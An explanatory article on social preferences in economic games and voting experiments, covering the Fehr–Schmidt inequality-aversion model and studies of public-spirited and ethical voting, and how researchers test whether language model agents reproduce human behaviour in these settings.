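# Do language model agents reproduce human concern for others in economic games and votes?

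## Other-regarding preferences and how experiments measure them

Other-regarding preferences, also called social preferences, depend on what other people receive as well as on one's own payoff. Economists contrast them with pure self-interest, and for about forty years have measured them with small games played for real money. More recently, researchers have put language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, into the same games and into votes over public money. Some want to know how the models behave, and others hope to use them as stand-ins for human subjects, who take time to recruit and expect payment. Both groups ask whether the models' decisions show the concern for others that people's decisions show.

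Suppose an experimenter gives Anna 10 dollars and lets her pass any part of it to a stranger in another room, who has nothing. The two will never meet, and the stranger cannot reward or punish her. If Anna is self-interested, she keeps all 10. If she passes 3, she gets nothing in return except a better outcome for the stranger.

Now suppose that the stranger has 20 dollars to Anna's 10, and that Anna can pay 1 dollar to destroy 5 of the stranger's. Inequality aversion is willingness to give up money to reduce the gap between one's own payoff and another's, whether one is ahead or behind, so an inequality-averse Anna may well pay. Altruistic concern is willingness to pay to help someone worse off, but not to reduce the payoff of someone better off, so an altruistic Anna leaves the richer stranger alone. Fehr, Epper and Senn (2022), in *Other-Regarding Preferences and Redistributive Politics*,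 had a broad sample of Swiss adults make many paid choices about dividing money with another participant, and found both kinds of people, along with a smaller selfish group. Anna's 10-dollar gift could not have distinguished the two motives, since both lead her to share when she is ahead.

### Four games

Anna's decision about the 10 dollars is a *dictator game*. One player, the dictator, divides a sum of money (the endowment) with a recipient who has no say. A purely self-interested dictator would give nothing. Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled earlier experiments, found that dictators gave 28.3% of the endowment on average and that 64% gave something. Because the recipient cannot respond, neither fear of retaliation nor hope of repayment can explain a gift, so giving is about as clear a sign of other-regarding preferences as these games offer. The amount still depends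 on the dictator's other options. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed Engel's data in 2014 and found his results robust, except that the option of taking money from the recipient made a significant difference, where Engel had reported none.

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a responder a share of a fixed sum (the pie). If the responder accepts, both get their shares; otherwise, both get nothing. A self-interested responder accepts anything above zero, and a self-interested proposer who knows this offers as little as possible. People behave differently in experiments. In *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen (2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the pie on average and responders refused 16% of offers. With larger pies,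 proposers offered a smaller share and responders refused less often.

Many offers stay close to an equal split even when the stakes are high. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) tabulates 875 offers from earlier experiments. Of these, 71% were between 40% and 50% of the sum being divided, and under 4% were below 20%. In one of those experiments, Indonesian subjects bargained over 200,000 rupiah, about three months' income, and 57% of their offers were still between 40% and 50%.

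A refusal is unusually informative. It costs the responder money and achieves nothing except that the proposer loses more. Neither self-interest nor altruistic concern can produce it in a one-shot game, which leaves dislike of being behind, or anger at what the proposer seems to have intended. Offers are much harder to read. A proposer who offers 40 out of 100 may want a fair split, or may want as much as possible and reckon that a stingy offer will end in zero for both. The distance between the 40% that proposers offer and the 28% that dictators give is a rough gauge of how much the veto adds. (Only rough, because the two averages come from different experiments with different people.)

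In the *trust game*, a first mover receives, say, 10 dollars and may send any part of it to a second mover. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, usually by three, and the second mover may then return any part of the larger sum. A self-interested second mover returns nothing, so a self-interested first mover, expecting this, sends nothing. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants, in which first movers sent 50% of their endowment on average. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), which assembled human averages for testing models, reports that second movers return 37% of the amount available to them. When the experimenter triples the money, a first mover needs a third of the tripled sum back to break even. A first mover who sends 5 dollars and gets back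 37% of 15 dollars therefore gains about 55 cents.

Sending money in this game can be a gift or an investment. To separate the two, experimenters compare it with giving in an otherwise identical dictator game, where the recipient cannot repay. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) describes two earlier comparisons in which expectations of repayment accounted for only a small fraction of the money sent. Much of what looks like trust may therefore be generosity. Returning money is less ambiguous because the second mover has nothing further to gain, but they may still be repaying a favour rather than acting out of concern for the other person's welfare.

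The amount sent also varies considerably around the 50% average, both between people and between studies. *The determinants of trust* reports that first movers in samples from six rich countries sent 6 units out of 10 on average; 40% sent exactly half, 28% sent everything, and 5% sent nothing. Two experiments in *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* produced averages of only 29% and 38%, against 51.6% in the original 1995 study. Comparing a model with a single human figure for trust therefore means choosing one point from a fairly wide range.

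The *public goods game* extends the problem to a group. Each player receives an endowment and decides how much to put into a common pool. Every player then earns a fixed return on every point in the pool, whoever put it there. Suchon and Théroude (2025), in *Cooperation across the inequality divide*, give the payoff of player *i* by a formula which, with the letter *m* for the return per point, is

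$$\pi_i = (e_i - c_i) + m\sum_{k=1}^{N} c_k$$

Here *e* is the endowment, *c* the contribution and *N* the number of players. Self-interest and group interest conflict when *m* is below 1 (so the giver loses by contributing a point) and *N* times *m* is above 1 (so the group gains).

In Bin Tareaf's version, four players start with 20 points each, and every player receives 0.4 points for each point in the pool. If all four contribute everything, the pool holds 80 points and each player ends with 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one player contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, the pool holds 60 points and everyone receives 24, so the free-rider, who kept the original 20, ends with 44. A player gets back only 0.4 of each point they contribute, whatever the others do, so a self-interested player contributes nothing. If all four players do this, each ends with 20 points, 12 fewer than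 if all had contributed everything.

In repeated public goods games, first-round contributions average near half the endowment and then fall as the rounds go on. In the final rounds of the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt reviewed, 73% of players gave nothing. Suchon and Théroude describe the prevalent explanation, conditional cooperation, in which most people contribute as long as others do, but a minority free-ride, and the rest see this and cut back. If this is right, a player who gives nothing in round ten may care as much about fairness as they did in round one. Early contributions are also ambiguous, because a purely selfish player may give at the start to keep the others giving.

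### The Fehr–Schmidt utility function

Verbal descriptions of fairness do not yield predictions about how much of a pie somebody will refuse. Fehr and Schmidt supplied a formula that does. For two players, the utility (the overall value) that player *i* gets from a result is

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha_i \max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \beta_i \max(x_i - x_j,\,0)$$

where $x_i$ is the player's own payoff and $x_j$ the other's. Alpha is the price of being behind: each dollar by which the other player leads takes alpha dollars off the value of the result. Beta is the price of being ahead. At most one of the two penalties applies at a time. If both parameters are zero, the formula reduces to self-interest. Fehr and Schmidt assume that alpha is at least as large as beta, because people mind being behind more than being ahead, and that beta is below 1, because at 1 a person would throw a dollar away merely to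 shrink their own lead. With more than two players, each player compares their own payoff with everyone else's in turn and averages the penalties.

Take the ultimatum responder. Let the pie be 1 and the offer be *s*, less than half. Accepting gives the responder *s* and leaves them behind by (1 − *s*) − *s*, or 1 − 2*s*. Refusing gives both players zero, with no gap, and so has utility zero. The responder accepts only if

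$$s - \alpha(1-2s) \ge 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s \ge \frac{\alpha}{1+2\alpha}$$

With alpha = 1, the threshold is one third. To such a responder, an offer of 30 out of 100 is worth 30 in money minus 1 × (70 − 30) = 40 for the gap, or −10, which is worse than the zero from refusing. An offer of 34 is worth 34 − (66 − 34) = 2, so the responder accepts. The threshold rises with alpha but never reaches one half, so no responder in this theory refuses an even split.

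The same threshold shows how far fear of refusal alone can push a proposer. From the ultimatum evidence Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have an alpha of 0 and accept any positive offer, 30% have 0.5 and hold out for a quarter, 30% have 1 and hold out for a third, and 10% have 4 and hold out for four ninths. A proposer with a pie of 100 who knows these shares but not which kind of responder is opposite faces these prospects:

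| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 29.7 |
| 25 | 60% | 45 |
| 33.3 | 90% | 60 |
| 44.4 | 100% | 55.6 |
| 50 | 100% | 50 |

In this calculation, an entirely selfish proposer offers a third. People offer 40% on average, so fear of refusal accounts for most of the average offer, and fairness or extra caution accounts for the rest. Fehr and Schmidt chose the shares to fit ultimatum data, so the calculation doesn't independently test their theory. But it does mean that a generous ultimatum offer, from a person or a model, is weak evidence of concern for the responder.

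In the dictator game the threat disappears and only beta matters. Passing one dollar costs the dictator a dollar and narrows the lead by two, because one side falls as the other rises. In symbols, a dictator who gives a share *s* of up to one half has utility

$$(1-s) - \beta(1-2s) = 1 - \beta + (2\beta - 1)\,s$$

which rises with *s* when beta exceeds one half and falls when beta is below it. The dictator therefore splits equally in the one case and keeps everything in the other.

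Beta also affects whether a player contributes to a public good. In the four-player game above, suppose the other three have put in all their points. A player who keeps everything earns 44 points but ends up 20 ahead of each of the others, for a utility of 44 − 20 × beta. A player who contributes everything earns 32, the same as the others, for a utility of 32. Contributing is therefore better only if beta is above 0.6. Even then, the player contributes only if they expect others to, since giving alone would leave them behind. The formula therefore produces a form of conditional cooperation.

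Fehr and Schmidt concede that their prediction for the dictator game is too extreme. In one experiment they cite, about 20% of dictators gave nothing, 20% gave half, and 60% gave something in between. The formula allows gifts in between only when a dictator's beta is exactly one half. They address this by making the penalty for being ahead grow more than proportionally with the lead. Each dollar given away then reduces the penalty by less than the one before, so some dictators stop before reaching an equal split.

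Later estimates of the two parameters vary a great deal. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found a mean alpha of 0.467 and a mean beta of 0.331. A responder with that alpha would refuse offers below about 24% of the pie, which is plausible. A dictator with that beta would give nothing, while real dictators give 28% on average. This mismatch arises partly because the model is linear and partly because averaging hides differences between people. A population in which some people have a beta of 0 and others 0.6 can contain many equal splitters, even though someone with its average beta would give nothing. Nunnari and Pozzi also found that 57 of the 145 estimates of alpha were zero or negative, and that estimates of alpha were higher in strategic games than in individual decisions, which makes it hard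 to treat a person's alpha as fixed across games.

Public goods games in which some players start richer than others challenge the Fehr–Schmidt function more directly. If players mainly want to narrow gaps in payoff, the rich should contribute a larger share of their endowment than the poor. Suchon and Théroude pooled individual decisions from 24 such experiments, with 7,650 participants, and found that the rich contributed a smaller share, which fell further as the inequality grew. The pattern fits players who try to match the proportion they think others give. For simplicity, Fehr and Schmidt also leave intentions out of the function, though they accept that people respond to them. Other functions include different things. Charness and Rabin's, for instance, includes the total payoff and the payoff of whoever is worse off. The Fehr–Schmidt function is still useful because it summarises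 a person's or a model's pattern of choices in two numbers.

### Voters who weigh the common good

Voting needs a slightly different model, because a voter chooses between outcomes for a whole population. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting*, describe a voter who weighs personal benefit against average benefit:

$$v_i(a) = (1-\gamma_i)\,u_i(a) + \gamma_i\,\frac{\mathrm{sw}(a)}{n}$$

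Here $u_i(a)$ is what voter *i* personally gains from alternative *a*, $\mathrm{sw}(a)$ is the sum of all voters' gains from *a*, *n* is the number of voters, and gamma, between 0 and 1, is the voter's level of public spirit. A voter with gamma at 0 considers only their own gain, and a voter with gamma at 1 considers only the average gain across all voters. The voter ranks the alternatives by the resulting values.

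Their example has 100 voters and two alternatives. Fifty voters gain 1 from *a* and nothing from *b*. The other fifty gain nothing from *a* and 100 from *b*. If everyone votes selfishly, the result is a tie, and the tie-break may select *a* even though *b* produces a hundred times as much benefit. The average benefit is 0.5 for *a* and 50 for *b*, so a supporter of *a* who puts weight gamma on the average benefit values *a* at (1 − gamma) + 0.5 × gamma and *b* at 50 × gamma. Any gamma above roughly 0.02 switches that voter to *b*. A very slight concern for others can therefore decide an election when the stakes are this lopsided, so a vote for *b* by a supporter of *a* would reveal very little about how strong that concern is.

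In this model, a public-spirited voter accepts any amount of inequality that raises the total, because the average does not depend on who gets what. An inequality-averse player with a high alpha or beta would pay to remove that inequality. *The Distortion of Public-Spirited Participatory Budgeting* (Bedaywi, Flanigan and colleagues, 2025) applies the model to participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on which public projects to fund from a fixed budget. A ballot provides evidence about gamma only when the voter's own favourite project differs from the one with the greatest average benefit.

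### Making a language model a subject

A language model takes in text and produces text, so a researcher can run one through an experiment by putting instructions like those a human participant would read on a screen into a prompt and counting the reply as the decision. A model used this way is a *language model agent*. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) calls it *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the idealised rational agent of economic theory.

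One experiment by Horton and colleagues illustrates the usual steps. It repeats a 1986 survey question about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from 15 to 20 dollars the morning after a snowstorm. About 82% of the original human respondents rated this unfair or very unfair. The researchers put the question to OpenAI's GPT-4 model, preceded by a *persona*, a description of a person or motive for the model to act out. The personas were political, ranging from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian". A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Answers to the same prompt are almost identical when it is near zero and vary more at higher settings. The researchers set it to 1 and collected 100 replies for each of six personas at each of four prices, 2,400 in all. The left-leaning personas always rated the rise to 20 dollars unfair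 or very unfair, while the conservative and libertarian ones were more tolerant of it.

Games with several players and rounds need a more elaborate setup. Bin Tareaf gives each agent a plain persona and a table of recent rounds, because the model has no other record of earlier play, and requires replies in a fixed format that a program can read. He sets the temperature to 0.7 and runs each multi-round game 30 times per model. Each run has a numbered random seed that fixes the order and pairing of the agents, so that others can rerun the same experiment.

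Experiments on models differ from those on people in ways that affect what the results mean. Nobody pays the model, so it doesn't give up real money the way Anna gave up her 3 dollars. A hundred replies come from one system rather than a hundred people, and how much they vary depends partly on the temperature the researcher picked. If the prompt assigns the model a persona who cares about equality, an equal split shows that the model can follow an instruction, but reveals little about what it does without one.

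Horton and colleagues worry that a model may repeat a famous result from memory, since the training text includes a large part of published social science. They reran the shovel question in ten other languages, in ten rewordings (in one, a bakery raises the price of bread before a holiday), and in ten versions that GPT-4 wrote to try to draw different answers. The main effects survived, which rules out recall of one particular sentence about shovels, but the model may still have absorbed the general lesson that people resent price rises in an emergency from the many texts that discuss it. Bin Tareaf goes further and changes the payoffs, so that the answer familiar from the literature is no longer the profitable one.

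### Four kinds of match

Whether a model "behaves like people" depends on what one compares. The human benchmark, the human result a model is compared with, may be from a matched sample that did the same task or an average from earlier studies. A matched sample is better because the trust results above varied so much between set-ups. A model can match either kind of benchmark in one respect but not in others.

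An *average match* means that the models' mean decision is close to the human mean. If the human mean were 28 points out of 100, a model that gave 28 in every dictator game would match it exactly. Researchers have to decide how close is close enough, and Bin Tareaf uses equivalence tests, which check whether the difference falls within a margin fixed in advance.

That same model would fail a test of *distribution match*, which requires a model's decisions to vary as human decisions do, with similar shares of selfish, fair and generous choices. Human dictators rarely all give the same amount. Engel's figures imply that about 36% give nothing, and others give half. Models' replies often vary too little. In the shovel experiment, about half of the combinations of persona and price produced 100 identical replies out of 100.

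In a *response match*, the models' decisions shift as human decisions do when payoffs, rules or rounds change. People offer a smaller share when the sum to be divided grows, and they contribute less to a public good as the rounds pass. A model that contributes half its points in round one, as people do, but still contributes half in round ten lacks a response match. Another model might start at the wrong level but move in the right direction. Its numbers would be a poor estimate of human behavior, but it might still help predict the direction in which a rule change will shift people's decisions.

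An *individual match* is the most demanding kind. The researcher models an agent on a particular person, using that person's interview, survey answers or earlier choices, and checks whether the agent decides as that person did. A set of agents could reproduce the human distribution exactly, with 36 selfish dictators in every hundred, and still fail this test if the selfish agents were not the ones modeled on the selfish people.

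## How people vote when their own gain conflicts with the common good

A player who gives away 3 dollars in a dictator game ends up 3 dollars poorer, but when a voter supports a policy that would cost them 3 dollars, the vote itself usually costs them nothing, because one ballot rarely changes the result. The chance that it does is called the *pivot probability*. If that chance is 1 in 100, voting for the policy costs the voter 3 cents on average. Economists have suspected since at least the 1970s that people might therefore be far more generous when voting than in a dictator game.

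### When one vote rarely decides anything

Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni tested the suspicion in *Moral Bias in Large Elections* (2009). Some participants, the active voters, each chose between a selfish option and an ethical one, and a random draw picked one of their choices to apply to everybody. The selfish option paid the active voters more. The ethical option paid most participants more, narrowed the gap between the groups and raised the lowest payoff. An active voter's chance of deciding the outcome was therefore 1 divided by the number of active voters, however the others voted. By changing that number, the researchers varied the chance from 1 in 11 to certainty.

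Morton and Tyran (2012), in *Ethical versus Selfish Motivations and Turnout in Small and Large Electorates*, report that when participants' own gain conflicted with the common good, about as many voted for the ethical option as for the selfish one, and that ethical votes became more common as a single vote became less likely to decide the outcome.

A concern for results alone has trouble explaining that rise. Suppose that a win for the ethical option would cost a voter *c*, and that the better outcome for other people is worth *b* to that voter. Suppose also that voting for it brings a satisfaction worth *d*, whoever wins. With pivot probability *p*, the voter prefers the ethical option if

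$$p\,b + d > p\,c, \quad\text{that is,}\quad d > p\,(c-b)$$

If *d* is zero, the voter chooses the same option at every pivot probability *p*. Now let *c* be 5 dollars, *b* 2 dollars and *d* 60 cents. When the vote is certain to decide the outcome, choosing the ethical option gives the voter satisfaction worth 2.60 dollars but costs 5 dollars, so the voter chooses the selfish option. When the chance of deciding the outcome is 1 in 11, the satisfaction is worth about 78 cents and the expected cost is about 45 cents, so the same voter chooses the ethical option. Feddersen and colleagues call a preference for the act itself *ethical expressive*. If this preference is common, an option that voters regard as morally better should do better in a large electorate than in a small one. This is the "moral bias" in their paper's title.

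A random draw lets experimenters control the pivot probability, but voters in a real election have to guess it from the size of the electorate and the likely split. Morton and Tyran ran online elections among 6, 60 and 600 Danish adults, and later among 6, 30 and 300. Each voter belonged to group 1, which earned more if party 1 won, or group 2, which earned more if party 2 won. They could vote for either party or abstain, and voting cost most of them 1 or 5 kroner (a dollar was worth about 5). In the second set of elections, two thirds of voters belonged to one group, and a majority voter's chance of being decisive fell from about 42% in the smallest electorate to almost zero in the largest.

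| Election | Kroner if party 1 wins (group 1 / group 2) | Kroner if party 2 wins (group 1 / group 2) | Share of group 1 voting for party 2, first experiment | Same, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15 / 5 | 5 / 15 | 8% | 3% |
| Ethical, equal result | 19 / 5 | 15 / 15 | 11% | 9% |
| Ethical, unequal result | 19 / 5 | 15 / 19 | 15% | 10% |

In the baseline election, members of group 1 had no ethical reason to support party 2, yet some did, presumably by mistake or out of carelessness. If similar numbers did so in the other elections, ethical motives account for only about 3 to 7 percentage points of the votes. In the first experiment, the increase over the baseline was statistically significant only in the election with the unequal result. In the second, it was significant in both elections.

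In Morton and Tyran's second experiment, 10% to 15% of the minority group also voted for the majority's party, even in elections where that party was worse by every ethical standard the researchers applied. They interpret this as bandwagon voting, or support for whichever side looks likely to win. These votes partly cancelled the ethical ones, and party 2 never averaged as much as 45% of the vote.

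The size of the electorate made no significant difference to ethical voting or to abstention. The second experiment showed voters a picture with a figure for each member of the electorate, so they almost certainly knew how many there were. But they may not have worked out that, with 299 other voters, their own vote was almost worthless. Feddersen and colleagues' participants faced a much simpler calculation. The Danish voters did respond to money when its effect was obvious. In both experiments, many more abstained when voting cost 5 kroner than when it cost 1.

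The two ethical elections also provide a small test of whether ethical voters cared more about equality or about the total gain. In a large, evenly divided electorate, half of all other voters belong to the other group. Under the Fehr–Schmidt function, which averages the gaps between a voter's payoff and everyone else's, a member of group 1 values a win for party 1 at 19 − 7 × beta. With the equal result, a win for party 2 is worth 15, so the voter crosses over if beta is above 4/7. With the unequal result, a win for party 2 leaves group 1 behind and is worth only 15 − 2 × alpha, so crossing over requires a higher beta. Inequality-averse voters should therefore cross over less often when the result is unequal. Public-spirited voters, who weigh the average gain, should cross over more often, because the gamma they need falls from 4/7 to 4/9. Slightly more people crossed over when the result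 was unequal, which fits concern for the total better than inequality aversion, but the difference was small and was not significant in the second experiment.

### Voters who would rather not know

Momsen and Ohndorf (2022), in *Expressive voting versus information avoidance*, count Tyran's 2004 experiment among those that found no general effect of pivot probability, but add that it found some expressive voting when the cost to the voter was low. Momsen and Ohndorf's own experiment did find an effect of pivot probability, but also showed that the effect was easy to remove.

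Students in Innsbruck voted in groups of 3 or 11 between two options that differed in how much each member earned and how much money went to real carbon offsets. Option A always put 15 points per member into offsets, and option B put in either 0 or 30, with equal chances. Ten points were worth one euro. In about half the rounds, the option that paid members more put less into offsets.

When the screen showed the contributions and the ethical option cost each member 50 cents or 1 euro, 57% of votes in groups of 3 were selfish, compared with 41% in groups of 11. Momsen and Ohndorf estimated from the students' votes that the average chance of one vote deciding the outcome was 46% in the small groups and 14% in the large ones. So far, these results are what Feddersen and colleagues would predict.

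At costs of 1.50 or 2 euros, however, the selfish share was 70% in the small groups and 76% in the large ones. A voter in a large group now had about an 8% chance of being decisive, so an ethical vote cost around 13 cents on average. That is less than the roughly 35 cents it cost in a small group when the stakes were low, yet the votes were much more selfish. Perhaps the students looked mainly at the sums on the screen and made little allowance for the chance that their vote would not matter. They may also have been considering one another. At 2 euros, the greener option took 20 points from every member to put an extra 15 per member into offsets, so it was less obviously the better thing to do.

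In another version, voters couldn't see what option B did for the climate until they clicked a button. Clicking nominally cost one cent, but rounding cancelled the charge. Many students still didn't click. At the lower stakes, selfish votes rose to 66% in groups of 3 and 65% in groups of 11, nearly eliminating the difference between small and large groups. The large groups, which had voted more ethically when everything was visible, changed more.

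Momsen and Ohndorf explain this by the discomfort of acting against one's own ideals. A voter who knows that the better-paid option harms the climate can avoid that discomfort by voting ethically, which sacrifices little expected pay when the vote is unlikely to change the result. A voter who doesn't know can avoid it by not finding out, which sacrifices even less. In groups of 11, only 18% of the students who looked and found a conflict voted selfishly, but students who chose to look probably cared more to begin with. Most voting experiments show everyone's payoffs next to the options, whereas real voters often have to find out for themselves who gains and who loses. These experiments may therefore make real voters seem more considerate than they are.

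### Redistribution and the voter in the middle

Some votes directly decide how much the rich should give to the poor. *Inequality Aversion and Voting on Redistribution* (Höchtl, Sausgruber and Tyran, 2011) showed, using groups of five students, that the number of fair-minded voters matters less in such votes than their position among the voters. Each group had both "rich" and "poor" members, assigned at random, and voted 15 times on a level of redistribution from 0 to 21. The computer applied the median of the five votes.

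Redistribution narrowed the gap between rich and poor members but also wasted money. At level 1, a rich member earned 200 points and a poor one 60. At level 8 they earned 132 and 92, and at level 21 both earned 27. A selfish rich voter would choose 1, and a selfish poor voter would choose 8, because the poor also lost money above that level. A poor member who voted for 11 would be giving up some of their own points to lower the earnings of the rich, like Anna paying to destroy some of the richer stranger's money.

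If three of the five members are rich and everyone votes selfishly, the votes are 1, 1, 1, 8 and 8, and the group gets the middle vote, 1. If one rich member votes for 5 out of sympathy for the poor, the votes become 1, 1, 5, 8 and 8, and the group gets 5, so the most generous of the three rich members decides the outcome.

With three poor members, the selfish votes are 1, 1, 8, 8 and 8. If one rich member instead chooses 5 and one poor member chooses 11, the votes become 1, 5, 8, 8 and 11, and the group still gets 8. The outcome would rise above 8 only if all three poor members chose more than 8. If one voter in five is fair-minded, the chance that at least one of three rich members is fair-minded is 49% (1 − 0.8³), while the chance that all three poor members are is less than 1% (0.2³).

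The experiment's results largely matched this reasoning. With a rich majority, the average outcome was 3.72, rather than the 1 predicted for selfish voters, and only 82 of 180 group decisions matched that prediction. In three of the twelve groups, the outcome averaged close to 8. At that level, each rich member earned 68 points less than at level 1, and each poor member earned 32 more. With a poor majority, the average outcome was 7.96, and 95% of decisions were exactly 8.

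In groups with a poor majority, only 32% of the rich members' votes were for the level that paid them most. Their other votes had almost no effect on the results, because the middle vote nearly always belonged to a poor member. Someone who saw only the results would therefore conclude that everyone was selfish. To compare how much voters, human or artificial, care about one another, a researcher needs more than the winning option and must look at individual ballots, such as those from the Zurich students later compared with language models.

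As a check, Höchtl and colleagues ran the same vote but picked the deciding member at random, so that everyone had a 1 in 5 chance whichever class was larger. The asymmetry disappeared, as expected, but the rich members also became nearly selfish, which was more surprising. Their average vote fell from 2.62 under majority voting to 1.28 when they were the majority, and from 3.89 to 1.50 when they were the minority. Only the second fall was statistically significant, and it fits the idea that people vote more generously when they expect to be outvoted. Some of the generosity under majority voting may therefore have come from people who didn't expect their votes to change the outcome.

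These rich voters also had a different idea of the common good from the one that seemed to attract the Danish voters. In a group with three rich members, moving from level 1 to level 8 lowers the total from 720 points to 580. A voter who cared only about the average would therefore have chosen level 1, as would a selfish rich voter. The rich voters who chose a higher level gave up part of the group's total to help its poorest members.

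Marina Agranov and Thomas Palfrey found much less generosity in *Equilibrium Tax Rates and Income Redistribution* (2015). Their participants received different wages, decided how much to work, and chose a tax whose proceeds the group shared equally. The resulting tax rates were almost exactly those that would have earned the median worker the most. The middle-voter effect alone could have produced this, but the researchers also found almost no altruism or inequality aversion in the individual votes. Their participants had worked for their incomes, whereas students in the Innsbruck experiment received theirs by lot. Höchtl and colleagues, who ran that experiment, suggest that people may be less willing to redistribute money that somebody has earned.

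A voter who benefits from a tax may also support it out of fairness, and researchers cannot separate the two motives from the vote alone. In an experiment at Brown University, Durante and Putterman had students choose tax rates both as observers, whose pay did not depend on the result, and as people whose own earnings were at stake. Any redistribution the observers chose must therefore have come from a view about what is fair or good for the others. According to Höchtl and colleagues, students were willing to redistribute in both roles, but became less so as redistribution cost them more or wasted more of the total. Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2016), in *Distributional Preferences and Political Behavior*, describe the later version of the study, which Durante and Putterman wrote with van der Weele and which also separated out the wish to insure oneself against ending up poor. Its main conclusion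 was that the wish to raise one's own payoff was the strongest of the three motives.

### Three kinds of people in Swiss referendums

Experiments with stakes of a few euros or kroner leave open whether the same motives operate in national politics. Switzerland is a convenient place to test this because its citizens vote on single policies several times a year. A vote for a party is harder to interpret, since a party stands for many things besides redistribution.

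In 2017, Fehr and colleagues gave 815 Swiss voters a series of choices about dividing money with an anonymous participant. In one, a person could take 850 points and leave the other 550, take 650 and leave the other 950, or pick one of five divisions in between, including 750 each. The equal split cost the person 100 points (2.50 francs) compared with the most selfish option and gave the other 200 more. In other choices the two payoffs rose and fell together, so a person could reach equality only by giving up money to make the other lose some too. The researchers paid each participant for one choice picked at random.

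The second sort of choice separates inequality aversion from altruistic concern. To sort people into types, the researchers used an algorithm that compares all of a person's choices in 14 such situations and puts people who chose similarly into the same group. Nobody told it how many groups to find. It found three:

- **Inequality-averse, 51%.** They mostly chose equal payoffs, whether this meant raising the other person's payoff or lowering it.
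- **Altruistic, 34%.** They usually gave up money to help someone worse off, but practically never to reduce the payoff of someone better off.
- **Predominantly selfish, 15%.** They mostly took whichever option paid them most.

The types are less sharply separated than they appear from the percentages. When Fehr and colleagues looked at each person's typical (median) choice in the two sorts of situation, about 33% chose exact equality in both, 27% fitted the altruistic pattern exactly and 12% fitted the selfish one exactly. The algorithm assigned the remaining 28%, who fell somewhere in between, to the type they most resembled. Still, the types predicted people's choices in further decisions that the algorithm had not used, and two of the researchers found the same three types among about 4,000 Danes.

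The participants also said whether they would support four proposals if a vote took place "this weekend": a cap on the highest salary in a company at 20 times the lowest, a minimum tax rate on high incomes and large fortunes, a national minimum wage, and an unconditional basic income. The Swiss had already voted on identical or similar versions of all four. The researchers scored each answer as 1 for support, 0 for "don't know" and −1 for opposition, and averaged the four scores.

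This measure consists entirely of survey answers, and people say yes more readily in a survey than in a vote. Polls before the actual referendums had put average support for the original proposals at 41.5%, but only 31% voted for them. Still, the survey answers seem to show where support lies. For the two proposals that matched earlier referendums exactly, cantons with more support in the survey tended to have more yes votes in the referendums, with a rank correlation of 0.61 (1 would mean the same order). Two years later, the researchers gave participants 20 francs to keep or donate, and those who had favoured redistribution in the survey gave more to groups campaigning for it.

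Self-interest explains a lot of the answers. Among selfish participants, support for redistribution was 0.92 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) lower in the top income bracket than in the bottom one. Poor participants of all three types gave similar answers, which makes sense, since even a selfish person with a low income would gain from redistribution.

The types differ in their support for redistribution among people with above-median incomes, who are more likely to lose money from it. In this group, inequality-averse participants supported redistribution more than selfish ones did by 57% of a standard deviation, and altruistic participants by 43%. These figures control for education, occupation, canton, trust, beliefs about success and several other factors. Fehr and Schmidt's function may explain why income matters. Someone near the top is ahead of most people,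 so beta, the dislike of being ahead, applies to most of their comparisons and gives them a reason to support redistribution against their financial interest. For someone near the bottom, alpha, the dislike of being behind, adds little because their financial interest already favors redistribution.

The evidence that income has less influence on people with social preferences is weaker than those two figures. Fehr and colleagues tested directly whether support falls less steeply with income among inequality-averse participants than among selfish ones. The difference was significant only at the 10% level, and for altruistic participants it was not significant even at that level.

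People's choices about money also helped predict which policies they liked. The salary cap and the minimum tax on the rich mainly bring down high incomes, and inequality-averse participants clearly favoured them more than selfish participants did. Altruistic participants also favoured them more than selfish participants did, but the difference was only about half as large and not statistically significant. This is much as one would expect of people who would not pay to reduce a richer stranger's payoff.

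Beliefs about success followed a similar pattern. People who attribute success to hard work usually support redistribution less than people who attribute it to luck or inheritance. Fehr and colleagues found this link among inequality-averse and altruistic participants but essentially not among selfish ones, who have no need to consider whether the rich deserve their money.

### American voters, and how much a correlation can prove

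Fisman and colleagues ran a comparable test in the United States, with 1,002 adults who each made 50 choices about dividing money with another American. The price of giving changed from one choice to the next, so that a dollar sacrificed sometimes gave the other person much more than a dollar and sometimes much less. The researchers summarised each person's choices with the utility function

$$u = \left[w\,x_s^{\,r} + (1-w)\,x_o^{\,r}\right]^{1/r}$$

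where $x_s$ is the person's own payoff, $x_o$ the other's, *w* the weight on oneself, and *r* a number no greater than 1. When *r* is 1, the person cares about the weighted total. As *r* falls, the smaller of the two payoffs counts for more, until in the extreme case only the smaller one matters.

Changing the price of helping the other person makes it possible to estimate *r*. When the price rises, someone who cares mostly about equality spends a larger share of the budget on helping, to keep the other person from falling behind. Someone who cares mostly about the total spends a smaller share, because the same money now adds less to it. By this measure, 58% of the participants leaned towards equality. About 31% gave themselves and the other person roughly equal weight, and 16% were selfish, which is close to the Swiss figure.

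Among the 766 people who reported voting for Barack Obama or Mitt Romney in 2012, those who leaned towards equality over a larger total were more likely to have chosen Obama, whom the researchers describe as the relatively pro-redistribution candidate. How generous or selfish people were, measured by *w*, the weight they put on themselves, had no significant connection with their vote.

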